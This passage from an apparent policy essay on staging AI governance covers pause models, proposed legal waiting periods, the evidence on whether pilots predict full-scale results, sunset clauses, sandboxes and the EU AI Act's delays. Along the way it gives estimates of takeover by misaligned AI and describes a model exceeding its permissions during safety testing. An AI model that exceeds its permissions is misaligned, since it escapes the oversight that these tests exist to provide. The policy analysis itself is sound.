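The plan also assumes that computing power will grow at the same rate whatever the laboratory does. But a company that served no customers for two and a half years would have no sales to pay for quadrupling its chips each year, so it would need funding from a government or from investors willing to wait that long.

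The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Li Gan says they are not estimates. They include the 18 months, the 75%, the rival's year and a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict outside assessment. The paper derives the productivity of safety research from that 40% by treating the assessment regime as a 12-month pause at the start. Other forecasters are less pessimistic. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Using those figures does not change the minimum productivity, but only because the paper lowers the ceiling in proportion.

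The model is more useful for showing when a pause adds little risk. Running the first AI system adds about 0.24% risk a month, so a year's pause at the start is relatively safe. At the end of the full-speed path, the system in use carries a state hazard of about 0.6 a month, so pausing there for a single month would mean a 45% chance of catastrophe. On these figures, Bostrom's late pause can be safe only if the finished system stays out of use while researchers study it.

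Slowing down does not protect anyone by itself, either. If the laboratory took twice as long over every advance but learned nothing more about safety, the 75% would rise to 87.5%, because its models would be in use for twice as long.

### A legal wait of 60 to 90 days

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower AI progress so that risk prevention could keep up. The Indian Express quotes Amodei's claim that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) suggested writing the wait of 60 to 90 days into law and letting an expert agency extend it substantially. Amodei still regards a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

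Two days later Gould and Bostock estimated how long such a wait would delay superintelligence, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI speeds up its own development. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37. They concluded that the proposals would not provide the extra year or two.

The delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose the new model would speed research up fivefold and the old one speeds it up fourfold. In a 60-day wait, the company does 240 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 300, and the new model then makes up the missing 60 in 12 days. The total delay is longer than one wait because the loss recurs with every new model and each later model starts from a later date.

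The AI Futures Project's figures are close. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That projection generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by two and four weeks, respectively. In the model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continues, as Anthropic has done, gains only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

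A four-month delay does little to slow AI development, but it is a short delay to accept in exchange for 60 days of testing on every new model before it does research, provided that a bad result can stop the model from being used.

Li Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much a delay could reduce the risk. In them, safety research at ordinary levels of effort removes 8.3% of later danger each month, a rate derived from the judgment that a year's delay at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. At that rate, an initial delay of 37 days would reduce the chance to about 71%, and one of 126 days to about 62%. A waiting period would spread its delay over many models, so part of the protection would arrive after the danger it was meant to reduce.

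Lifland welcomes the waiting period and wants it longer, but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. No American lead over China is that long, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China raced ahead, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

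Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how fast safety research reduces risk. Bringing a 20% risk down to 1% takes 1.3 years if the risk falls by 90% a year, 4.3 years if it falls by half and 10.4 years if it falls by a quarter. "A year or two" implies something near the first rate, and "many years" one of the slower ones. Neither of them has measured the rate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow for precautions, but says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

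The simulated delays also depend on forecasts that have recently changed a lot. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. The most bullish of them had previously given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of their model that changes mainly one assumption, letting AI improve more slowly at judging whether a research result has real value. In that variant, AI that outdoes top experts arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. This 20-month difference in the starting forecast is five times the delay that the 60-day wait is supposed to produce.

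Longer pauses may also be hard to end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably become an AI winter, a long collapse in funding. If so, a pause is itself nearly irreversible. wolajacy doesn't estimate how long a pause would have to last to cause this, but a 60-day wait, during which companies keep selling models and doing research, seems unlikely to be long enough.

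For now, Fist and Khan recommend steps that a government would not regret if the danger turned out to be small, and that would let it slow AI research later if it had to. These steps incur almost none of the four costs until a government uses them to slow research. Requiring companies to log when each new model starts work on their research, for instance, slows nobody down, and no agency could enforce a 60-day wait without such a log.

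## Do pilots predict what happens at full scale?

A waiting period allows time for a test, but the test is useful only if a small step reveals something about the large one. Governments have long tried policies in a few places before extending them to everyone, and the law requires drug companies to test in stages. Both practices have left records of what happened after the trial.

In most of these records, the effects shrink. Decades ago the sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law of evaluation", which says we should expect any new assessment of a large social programme to find no effect. Liebman (2024), in *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail*, writes that rigorous evaluations still almost always fail to find meaningful effects. Shrinkage has several causes, and each needs a different correction.

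### The trials that reach print

A nudge changes how an organisation presents a choice, for example through a reminder letter or a simpler form, without changing people's options or financial incentives. Many governments have "nudge units" that design and test nudges. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with every comparable trial that two of the largest American units had run. The published nudges raised take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the units' nudges.

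Nudges run by government units had about one-sixth of the effect reported in published academic trials, mostly for reasons other than scale. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. For example, academics more often met people in person, while the units mostly sent letters and emails.

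In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos compared 26 trials published in journals, with about 505,000 participants, to 126 trials run by nudge units, with 23 million. The median group that received a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the nudge-unit trials. A trial with 484 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 6.3 percentage points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the result is statistically significant only when chance pushes the measured effect above about 4.4 points, three times the true size. They also estimated that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten of the trials without a significant result, so journal readers mostly saw trials in which chance had inflated the effect.

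Forecasters who knew the published studies overestimated the effects in the units' trials. Their median guess was 4 points, while people who worked on nudges for a living guessed 1.95. A language model that learned about nudges from journals would probably make the same mistake, which may be one reason GPT-4 overestimated effect sizes in the survey experiments described earlier.

The remedy is to record every trial, including those that find no effect, as both units did. A company's leaders need the same record of its own pilots. If managers present only the pilots that went well, the leaders will be about as badly informed as the journal readers.

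### One contract, two employers

Kenya's contract-teacher programme worked under only one of the two organisations that managed it in a trial. Contract teachers work on fixed terms for less pay than civil servants, and earlier trials in several countries had found that they improved children's learning cheaply. When Kenya's government planned to hire them nationwide, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested the idea during the pilot phase, as reported in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018). They selected 192 government primary schools from all eight provinces and randomly divided them into three groups of 64. The first group got a contract teacher managed by the local branch of World Vision, an international charity, the second got one managed by the education ministry, and the third got none.

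The charity's teachers and the ministry's had identical contracts, but the charity's raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the ministry's had an effect indistinguishable from zero. Random assignment rules out the choice of schools as the cause, and differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Bold and colleagues point to delays in paying salaries and to the national teachers' union, which demanded permanent jobs at union wages for everyone the government hired. Contract teachers have a reason to work hard if renewal depends on performance, but less of one if they expect the union to win. Bold and colleagues call this part of the explanation tentative.

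The union was reacting to a plan for 18,000 teachers and probably would not have campaigned over a trial of 64. A pilot that ended before anyone announced the national plan might therefore have found a benefit under the ministry too.

The pilot also had little influence on the national program. It began in June 2010, and under political pressure the ministry hired the 18,000 teachers that October, a year before the pilot ended. Some versions of the contract had produced clear gains even in the ministry's schools, but the ministry did not adopt those versions nationally.

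Eva Vivalt, whose test of AI forecasts came up earlier, has examined how common such failures are. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2020) draws on 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, from deworming to microfinance. She reports that government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after she allowed for sample size.

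Vivalt also asked how well one study predicts another of the same programme elsewhere. Collins's *Generalisability* reports her published result, which is that one study correctly predicts the direction of another's effect 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and that a naive prediction of the effect's size is off by about 249%. Slides from 2019, which gave an earlier overall figure of 67%, show that accuracy varies widely by programme. Predictions of direction were right at least 90% of the time for bed nets against malaria, cash payments for school enrolment and text-message reminders for attendance, but barely better than chance for most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training. Part of the difference may be that a net stops mosquitoes in much the same way everywhere, while the effect of a loan depends on the local economy.

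On her website, Vivalt also estimated that a single evaluation typically improves a policy decision by 0.1% to 0.3%, and by 4.6% in the best case, when the study is among the first on its topic and the alternative would do nothing. She adds that the study's total value is higher because many governments can use it. A company that pilots its own unreleased model is closer to the best case, because no earlier study of that model exists, but it can't share the cost of the pilot with anyone.

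### Where China tries its policies

Few governments have used staging as systematically as China's. Its ministries usually try a policy at selected "experimentation points" and extend it nationwide if they judge it a success. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 such experiments conducted between 1980 and 2020. About 46% never became national policy, so the trials filtered out many ideas.

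China's planning commission instructs ministries to choose representative pilot sites. But in 81% of the experiments, the sites were richer than the places left out, and in half of all experiments the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

Wang and Yang estimate that career incentives and patronage account for nearly half of the tilt towards richer places. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment had a 22% better chance of promotion, while those in a failed one had no better chance. Leaders with more to gain from promotion joined more experiments. Ministries assigned 29% more experiments to a province after a minister who had worked there took over. The central government also avoided cities with recent unrest.

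Officials also tried harder during the trial. Counties in an experiment spent about 5% more on the policy's field, such as agriculture or education. When the policy became national, the other counties did not increase their spending similarly.

A well-informed central government could allow for all this. To test whether it did, Wang and Yang looked at luck unrelated to a policy's merits. Some counties, for instance, received windfalls from land sales because of their terrain and the national interest rate. When a windfall doubled a participating county's land revenue, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. When a markedly more ambitious leader replaced the local one mid-trial, the chance rose by 7.1 points. The government was evidently crediting policies with some of the results of their host counties' luck.

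The working paper estimates that a policy's effect on local growth fell by 74% when the policy spread beyond the trial sites. Places similar to the sites gained more than others, so the national policies tended to favour richer regions. The published article, by Wang and Yang (2025), keeps the three main findings about sites, effort and interpretation. Neither version establishes that China would have done better without trials, a question the working paper leaves for future research.

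The developer in the running example could easily repeat the pattern. The team that volunteers to use the new model for six weeks is likely to be the one with the most experience of AI tools, and its manager will know that the leadership is watching. The adviser predicted that teams with the model would finish 20% more experiments than the rest. If that gain shrank by as much as the Chinese growth effects did, the company-wide gain would be about 5%. Nobody knows whether it would, but the developer could ask the adviser for two forecasts, one for the pilot and one for full use, and score both.

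### Drug trials, where the gates are formal

Medicine has the most formal system of staged decisions. After laboratory and animal tests, a company takes a compound through three phases of human trials, and a regulator must approve it before doctors can prescribe it. The last column of the table gives the share of drug programmes that moved on from each phase between 2011 and 2020, according to a 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, and two research firms.

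| Phase | Usual participants | Main question | Moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? | 52% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work? | 29% |
| III | About 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work reliably, compared with a placebo or existing treatment? | 58% |
| Regulator's review | None | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

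About 8% of the drugs that enter phase I reach the market. Of those that get through phase II, 42% stop in phase III, although companies drop some for commercial reasons. A 2016 study by Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 640 drugs in late-stage trials and found that 54% failed. Of the failures, 57% did not work well enough and 17% were unsafe.

A failure rate of this size can occur even when phase II trials are well run, because most of the drugs that enter them don't work and some of those pass by luck. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase II and 20 of them really work. If the trials pass 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't, 16 good drugs and 8 useless ones go on to phase III. If phase III then passes 90% of the good ones and almost none of the others, 39% of the drugs that reached it fail, close to the real figure.

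The 42% doesn't carry over to AI models for the same reason. In the running example, 70% of models were sound from the start. If a pilot catches half of the faulty ones, 82% of the models that pass are sound.

AI governance could borrow the way drug companies and regulators decide whether a drug advances. For the decisive trials, the company names the outcome that will count before it sees results, compares patients who get the drug with patients who don't, and gives the data to a regulator that gains nothing from sales. In contrast, China's ministries chose the sites, ran the experiments and judged them, and Kenya's ministry went ahead before it had any results.

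### Corrections that people have tried

One way to make pilot sites more representative is to assign them instead of relying on volunteers. In China, experiments with centrally assigned sites were closer to representative than those open to volunteers, but ministers also used assignment to favour their former provinces. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, also find that the turn towards central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation of policies, often at a real economic cost.

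Extending the trial to different kinds of places worked better in one case. From 2003, China let more than 1,100 counties deal directly with their provinces over money, bypassing the cities above them. The first counties were much richer than average, and by 2007 the new ones were poorer. Wang and Yang found that the reform helped growth in the richer counties and hurt it in the poorer ones, so a trial limited to the first counties would have shown only the gains. They also found that the net effect would have been about zero if the reform had covered the whole country. The government ended the experiment in 2015 without extending it nationwide.

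Having the people who will run the full programme also run the pilot corrects for extra effort. The ministry's trial in 64 Kenyan schools did this, and its results were a correct warning. In 2016, economists led by Abhijit Banerjee published a study of Pratham, an Indian charity that teaches children in groups according to what they can already do. The method had worked well with volunteers outside school. In two states, government teachers took the training but didn't use the method. In a third, Haryana, schools set aside an hour a day for it under official supervision, and language scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations. In Uttar Pradesh, the charity's own people ran short camps inside the schools, and scores rose by 0.70. The researchers learned from the failures what to change, but the gain was still largest where the charity ran the teaching itself.

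Some effects of a programme appear only when many people take part. Bruno Crépon and colleagues designed a French experiment on job counselling for young graduates, published in 2013, to measure such effects. They randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers offered counselling in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After eight months, those assigned to counselling were more likely to have a stable job. But part of the gain came at the expense of jobseekers who got no counselling, and it didn't last, so the programme did little good overall. An ordinary trial would have compared the two groups and counted the losses of the uncounselled as part of the programme's benefit.

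An AI developer could copy the design by giving a new model to none of the teams at some sites, half at others and all at the rest. If faults arise when copies of the model work with one another's output, they should become more frequent as the share of teams using it rises, even though each team's own work looks the same as before.

Outcomes that take longer to appear than the trial lasts are harder to assess, because the trial has to measure something else in their place. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients on one of two such drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

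Early results can sometimes predict later ones. Susan Athey and colleagues showed that researchers could have estimated the nine-year effect of a Californian job-training programme on employment from the first year and a half of data. This works when earlier records show how early and late results are related. No developer yet has such records for the faults that a model passes to its successor.

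### Harms that are rare or appear above a threshold

Nearly all of this evidence concerns average benefits. It gives leaders good reason to expect a smaller productivity gain at full scale than a pilot suggests. It is less informative about safety, although the same biases probably apply, since a careful team under observation will also have fewer accidents than an ordinary one.

The closest parallel to a rare AI harm is a rare side effect of a medicine. American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in 1998. In its trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with 1 of 4,633 who got a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. After the vaccine came into wider use, researchers linked it to about one extra case per 10,000 infants, and its maker withdrew it in 1999. The makers of the next two vaccines tested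 each in trials of more than 60,000 infants before licensing and found no increase in blockages. Later monitoring found an increase, though it was several times smaller than RotaShield's.

The same arithmetic applies to the developer's first gate, where safety testers run 500 tasks. If the model never exceeds its permissions in those tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 600 breaches a week at 100,000 tasks a week. AI developers have an advantage over vaccine makers because they can run a few hundred thousand more test tasks fairly cheaply. But extra tasks help only if they resemble the ones that cause the fault. A harm that needs an unusual situation, such as an outsider trying to corrupt the model, may never occur in testing, however many tasks are run.

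A harm that appears only above some level of capability is a worse problem, and a long run of successful pilots can mislead people about it. Suppose the leadership thinks there is a 20% chance that one of the next ten capability improvements will cross a dangerous threshold, with each equally likely to do so. The first step then carries a 2% risk. If nine steps pass safely, the tenth carries a risk of 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. The total remaining risk has fallen from 20% to 2.4%, but the next step is slightly riskier than the first was, so the nine successful pilots don't justify shortening the tenth.

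Drug developers face a threshold of this kind in phase I, when they raise the dose in small steps and stop if side effects appear. Side effects usually grow gradually with the dose, so the early ones are a warning. In London in 2006, six healthy men received the first human dose of an antibody called TGN1412, one five-hundredth of the amount that had been safe in animals. All six were in intensive care within a day. The researchers had dosed them minutes apart, too close together for the first man's reaction to stop the other doses. Regulators now expect developers of high-risk drugs to treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next, which protects the later volunteers but not the first.

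## Laws that expire, phase in or wait

Drug regulators can insist that a single volunteer takes the first dose, but legislatures can rarely start that small because a statute usually binds everyone it covers from the same day. Legislatures can still keep a law revisable by setting a date on which it ends, bringing in its duties one group at a time, letting a few firms test products under supervision, or holding off until they know more. Governments have tried all of these, and some of the records go back fifty years.

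### Ending by default

A sunset clause shifts the burden of gathering votes from a law's opponents, who would otherwise have to repeal it, to its supporters, who have to renew it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) traces the device back to at least the colonial era. American colonial legislatures had committees to report on temporary laws that needed renewing, and the US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit because it would make Congress reconsider, by a formal vote in front of its constituents, whether to keep an army.

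Gersen calls this "staged decisionmaking". Legislators know more by the second vote, and the fear that led them to pass the law may have faded. Lobbyists also have to come back, so legislators can punish a firm that misled them about what a rule would cost. He would make temporary law the default where a risk is new and people are likely to overreact. Where the first decision is probably right, he prefers a permanent law, because a second vote takes effort and makes it easy for opponents to end a good rule.

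He also sees ways temporary laws can fail. Legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary, and then renew it with as little care. The length of the term matters too, because lobbyists will probably treat a ten-year law as permanent until the expiry date gets close. But he does not accept that temporary laws clearly take more legislative effort overall. Although they need a second vote, a short-lived law is probably easier to pass, and few people will fight to repeal a law that is about to expire.

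Firms object that they can't plan around a rule that may expire. Ranchordás (2015) answers in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that this gives more certainty in the long run.

In the earlier example, a rule against publishing certain model weights cost 30 and had a 0.3 chance of preventing a harm worth 200, so passing it permanently was worth 0.3 × 200 − 30 = 30. Suppose 6 of the cost falls in the first period and 24 later, and that by the end of the first period everyone knows whether the harm is real. If a sunset clause then ends the rule unless legislators renew it, and they renew it only when the harm is real, the expected cost falls to 6 + 0.3 × 24 = 13.2. This raises the rule's value by 16.8, to 46.8. But if legislators renew an unneeded rule with probability r, the clause adds only 16.8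 × (1 − r), or about 1.7 when r is 90%.

### What the state reviews abolished

American states have the longest record of how often legislators let something end. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976 and Texas passed the second in 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which runs the reviews in Texas, says 34 more states have since adopted some version.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the procedure, which takes nearly two years. An agency approaching its end date first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff take confidential comments from the public, investigate and publish recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, then hears testimony, votes and reports to the legislature. If the legislature passes a bill, the agency typically gets another 12 years. If it doesn't, the agency has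 up to a year to wind up its business.

The schedule covers 134 bodies, and the reviewers first ask whether the state still needs each one. The law also requires them to ask whether the agency uses AI systems, how it oversees them and how they affect its ability to do its job. A Texas agency that relies on an AI adviser will therefore eventually have to account for it, though possibly not for a decade.

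The commission counts 603 reviews since 1977 in *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, about one for every fourteen reviews, and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their functions. An agency's work can continue after the agency is abolished. In 2025 legislators ended the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its bill, but a separate law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department.

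Other states show a similar pattern. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) covers 505 reviews from 11 states, nearly all from between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures let 104 boards or laws end (21%). Ohio accounts for 79 of those, because it reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the figure is about 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended no boards or laws in a combined 48 reviews.

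Most agencies may deserve to continue, so a low rate of abolition doesn't prove that the reviews failed. The reviews often change an agency without ending it. In Texas, about 80% of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. After a 2002 review, Maryland closed its board for electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, and gave the board's work to a committee of the nursing board.

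It is harder to say whether states are better off with sunset laws. The Texas commission credits itself with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for each dollar it has received since 1985. Baugus and Bose cite a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, which found that states with sunset laws spend slightly less than others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They suggest that both findings could be true if the states that adopted reviews were wasteful to begin with and have since caught up with the rest. That is possible, but the figures would look the same if the reviews had done nothing.

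Gersen reports that general reviews of this kind fell out of favour quickly after the 1970s, because they took agencies and committees a lot of effort and had uncertain benefits. By 2010 five states had repealed their sunset laws, and Florida followed in 2011.

Legislators can also use the deadline to bargain. In 2009 the bill to continue the Texas Department of Transportation failed, and the Texas Comptroller records that the state had to hold a special session to keep the department going. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants to remove the automatic deadline. It complains that interest groups attach their own demands to these bills because the legislature has to pass them, and that agencies have grown as a result. Nobody in Texas meant to abolish the roads department, so its end date worked only as a threat and could not test whether the state needed the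 department.

### Surveillance powers that Congress kept renewing

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, under the kind of conditions for which Gersen recommends temporary laws. It set 16 of the Act's surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions and a debate that Gersen calls "particularly intense", Congress made 14 of them permanent.

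One of the other two, section 215, let the FBI obtain business records with an order from a secret court. Congress extended it nine times, six of them for a year or less, before letting it lapse in March 2020. Section 702, enacted in 2008, lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

Some of these votes did produce an evaluation. The 2006 law ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of its powers, and in 2007 he reported serious misuse of national security letters, which are demands for records that the FBI issues without a judge. But from 2006 the government also used section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and none of the section's renewals made this public. Congress extended the section for four years in 2011 while the programme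 was still secret, and the public learned of it only in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the documents.

The expiry date did matter after the leak. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it could not find a case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The section was due to end on 1 June 2015, and on 2 June the president signed a law that extended it without bulk collection. Without that deadline, critics would still have had the evidence from the leak and the board, but they would have had to win a vote on a bill that Congress was free to ignore.

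Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* explains why renewals can have so little to do with a policy's results. It models renewal as a choice between the temporary policy and whatever permanent law returns when it ends, and finds that the outcome depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent law. The cases fit this model well. When section 215 lapsed, an older and narrower power to obtain records returned, and investigators could still use the expired version in cases already open. If the Texan transport department had lapsed, the state would have had nobody in charge of its highways.

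A legislature that wants a real decision when an AI rule reaches its sunset date needs to write in a fallback it could accept, such as a lighter reporting duty that stays when a testing requirement ends. If the fallback is no rule at all, the rule's supporters will call any lapse reckless, whatever the evaluation found.

Temporary rules also distort the evidence of how they would work if they were permanent. In 2002, after insurers had withdrawn cover for terrorism, Congress agreed to share their losses for three years. Gersen sees the benefit of waiting for better estimates of the risk, but warns that insurers who expected the scheme to end would behave differently than under a permanent one, so Congress would learn little from watching them. The scheme is now due to run until at least the end of 2027. Similarly, if Congress enacted Amodei's proposed waiting period for a single year, a developer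 could hold its biggest model back until the year was over, and legislators would see only that the rule had cost little and found no problems.

*After the sunset* shows that a temporary law can also change behaviour that doesn't depend on enforcement, and that some of these changes outlast the law. After a temporary AI rule ends, a developer may keep the testing team it built for the rule, or keep its research abroad if the rule led it to move.

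Expiry, then, reliably leads to a new vote. It also leads to an evaluation when the law assigns someone to do it, gives them access to the records and requires them to report before the vote. Legislators cannot make lobbyists forecast a rule's effects, but they could ask an AI adviser that recommended the rule to do so. Before the first vote, it would forecast the compliance cost and the number of faults the rule will catch, and legislators would see how accurate it had been when they vote on renewal.

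### Testing under supervision

A regulatory sandbox lets regulators gather evidence before a rule applies fully or a product reaches everyone. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental lawmaking in the EU*, defines it as a legal regime that waives or modifies the rules, or gives tailored guidance, for a limited time and a limited number of firms. Unlike the sandboxes in the economic models described earlier, which hold adoption back, a financial sandbox usually lets a firm do something sooner than it otherwise could.

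Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016, and dozens of countries have copied it. In it, a firm tests a new financial product on real customers, within limits and with safeguards agreed with the regulator. In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied and the authority accepted 50.

The best evidence on results comes from a 2024 study of the British sandbox by the economist Giulio Cornelli and colleagues. They used differences in when firms entered to separate the effect of entry from general trends. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. Cornelli and colleagues attribute this partly to lower regulatory costs and partly to investors knowing more about a firm that a regulator has examined closely.

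These benefits to firms don't show whether the authority spotted harmful products it would otherwise have missed, or wrote better rules because of what it saw, which are the outcomes that would matter most for AI. The sandbox also shares the selection problem of China's policy trials, because the authority chose firms that seemed ready and useful to consumers. Firms in a sandbox also know that their regulator is watching.

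The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with others. To use a sandbox, a developer agrees a testing plan with the national authority. If the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority won't fine it for breaches, but the developer remains liable for any damage. The developer then gets a written report that it can use to show that it complies. Spain started before the Act was final and in 2025 chose twelve high-risk systems for its first round.

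If all 27 member states ran a twelve-system sandbox at once, they would test only 324 systems. A fault that affects one system in a thousand would have a 28% chance of appearing in at least one of them. The sandboxes are therefore more useful for finding out whether firms understand the rules than for finding rare dangers.

The Act's timetable also made it hard to learn from sandboxes. The deadline for opening one was the day the main duties for high-risk systems began, so a state that used all the time it had would have learned nothing from its sandbox by then.

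### Start dates that move

Ranchordás (2015) calls a provision that delays a rule's start a sunrise clause, and recommends it when regulators cannot predict how a risky technology will develop. The delay lets innovators adjust to the coming limits without having to stop. The EU designed the AI Act to take effect in stages, with the simplest rules first and the most burdensome last. It changed the later dates in a 2026 amending law known as the Omnibus.

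| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

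The EU postponed the duties because the early phases had shown that regulators weren't ready, not because they had shown that AI was less dangerous than the EU had thought. The technical standards that firms were supposed to follow were late, and several governments had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act.

The EU AI Act had a phased start rather than a staged decision, because each phase began on a calendar date, whatever had happened in the phase before it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed something closer to a staged decision. The high-risk duties would have started a fixed time after it confirmed that the standards were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law kept those dates but dropped the condition. Fixed dates are easier for firms to plan around, but if the standards are late again, the EU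 will have to choose between enforcing rules that firms don't know how to follow and postponing them again.

The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have begun. Firms that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than they needed to. Some of them may wait next time, which would make another postponement more likely.

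Colorado also delayed an AI law. In May 2024 it passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI, with duties starting on 1 February 2026. Companies and the governor wanted changes, but legislators could not agree on them in a special session in August 2025, so they moved the start to 30 June 2026.

Both cases show that legislators can postpone a rule fairly easily before it starts, but find it harder to change what the rule covers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives an example from the AI Act. The Act lets a regulator adjust which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk", but the statute itself attaches the duties to models rather than to the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a developer that modifies a model has made a new one, which would have to meet all the requirements again. Changing what the duties attach to would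 take another law.

### Whether to legislate yet

A legislature that has not yet passed a law can avoid this trouble altogether by waiting. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that when the gap between technology and the law widens in a new market, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise. He borrows a point about investment from the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, that the choice is always between adopting now and deferring the decision, rather than between adopting and not adopting.

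His strongest point is that AI is still subject to law while governments wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to discrimination law, consumer protection and the power to recall products. He concedes that the government's option to wait creates uncertainty for businesses, which often lobby for clear rules to escape it. But he thinks a badly written state law would leave them worse off. What happened in Brussels and Colorado supports him, since firms there got a law and still faced uncertainty.

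His argument is weaker on what happens at the end of the wait. As an earlier section showed, option value can favor acting early as well as waiting, and waiting helps only if the government learns something and then acts on it. In the weights example, waiting was worth 51.9 − 60s, where s is the share of the harm that becomes permanent during the wait. This assumed the government always acts once it knows the harm is real. If it acts with probability e, waiting is worth e × (51.9 − 60s).

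If none of the harm has become permanent, waiting beats a permanent rule, worth 30, only if e is above 58%. If a fifth of the harm is permanent, e must be above 75%. A temporary rule with perfect renewals was worth 46.8, so for waiting to beat it, e would have to exceed 90% even if no harm had become permanent. The state reviews suggest that renewals are far from perfect, and if legislators renewed nine in ten unneeded rules, this threshold would drop to 61%. Rinehart's case for waiting is therefore strongest where a legislature acts fairly reliably but would struggle to drop a rule once it had one.

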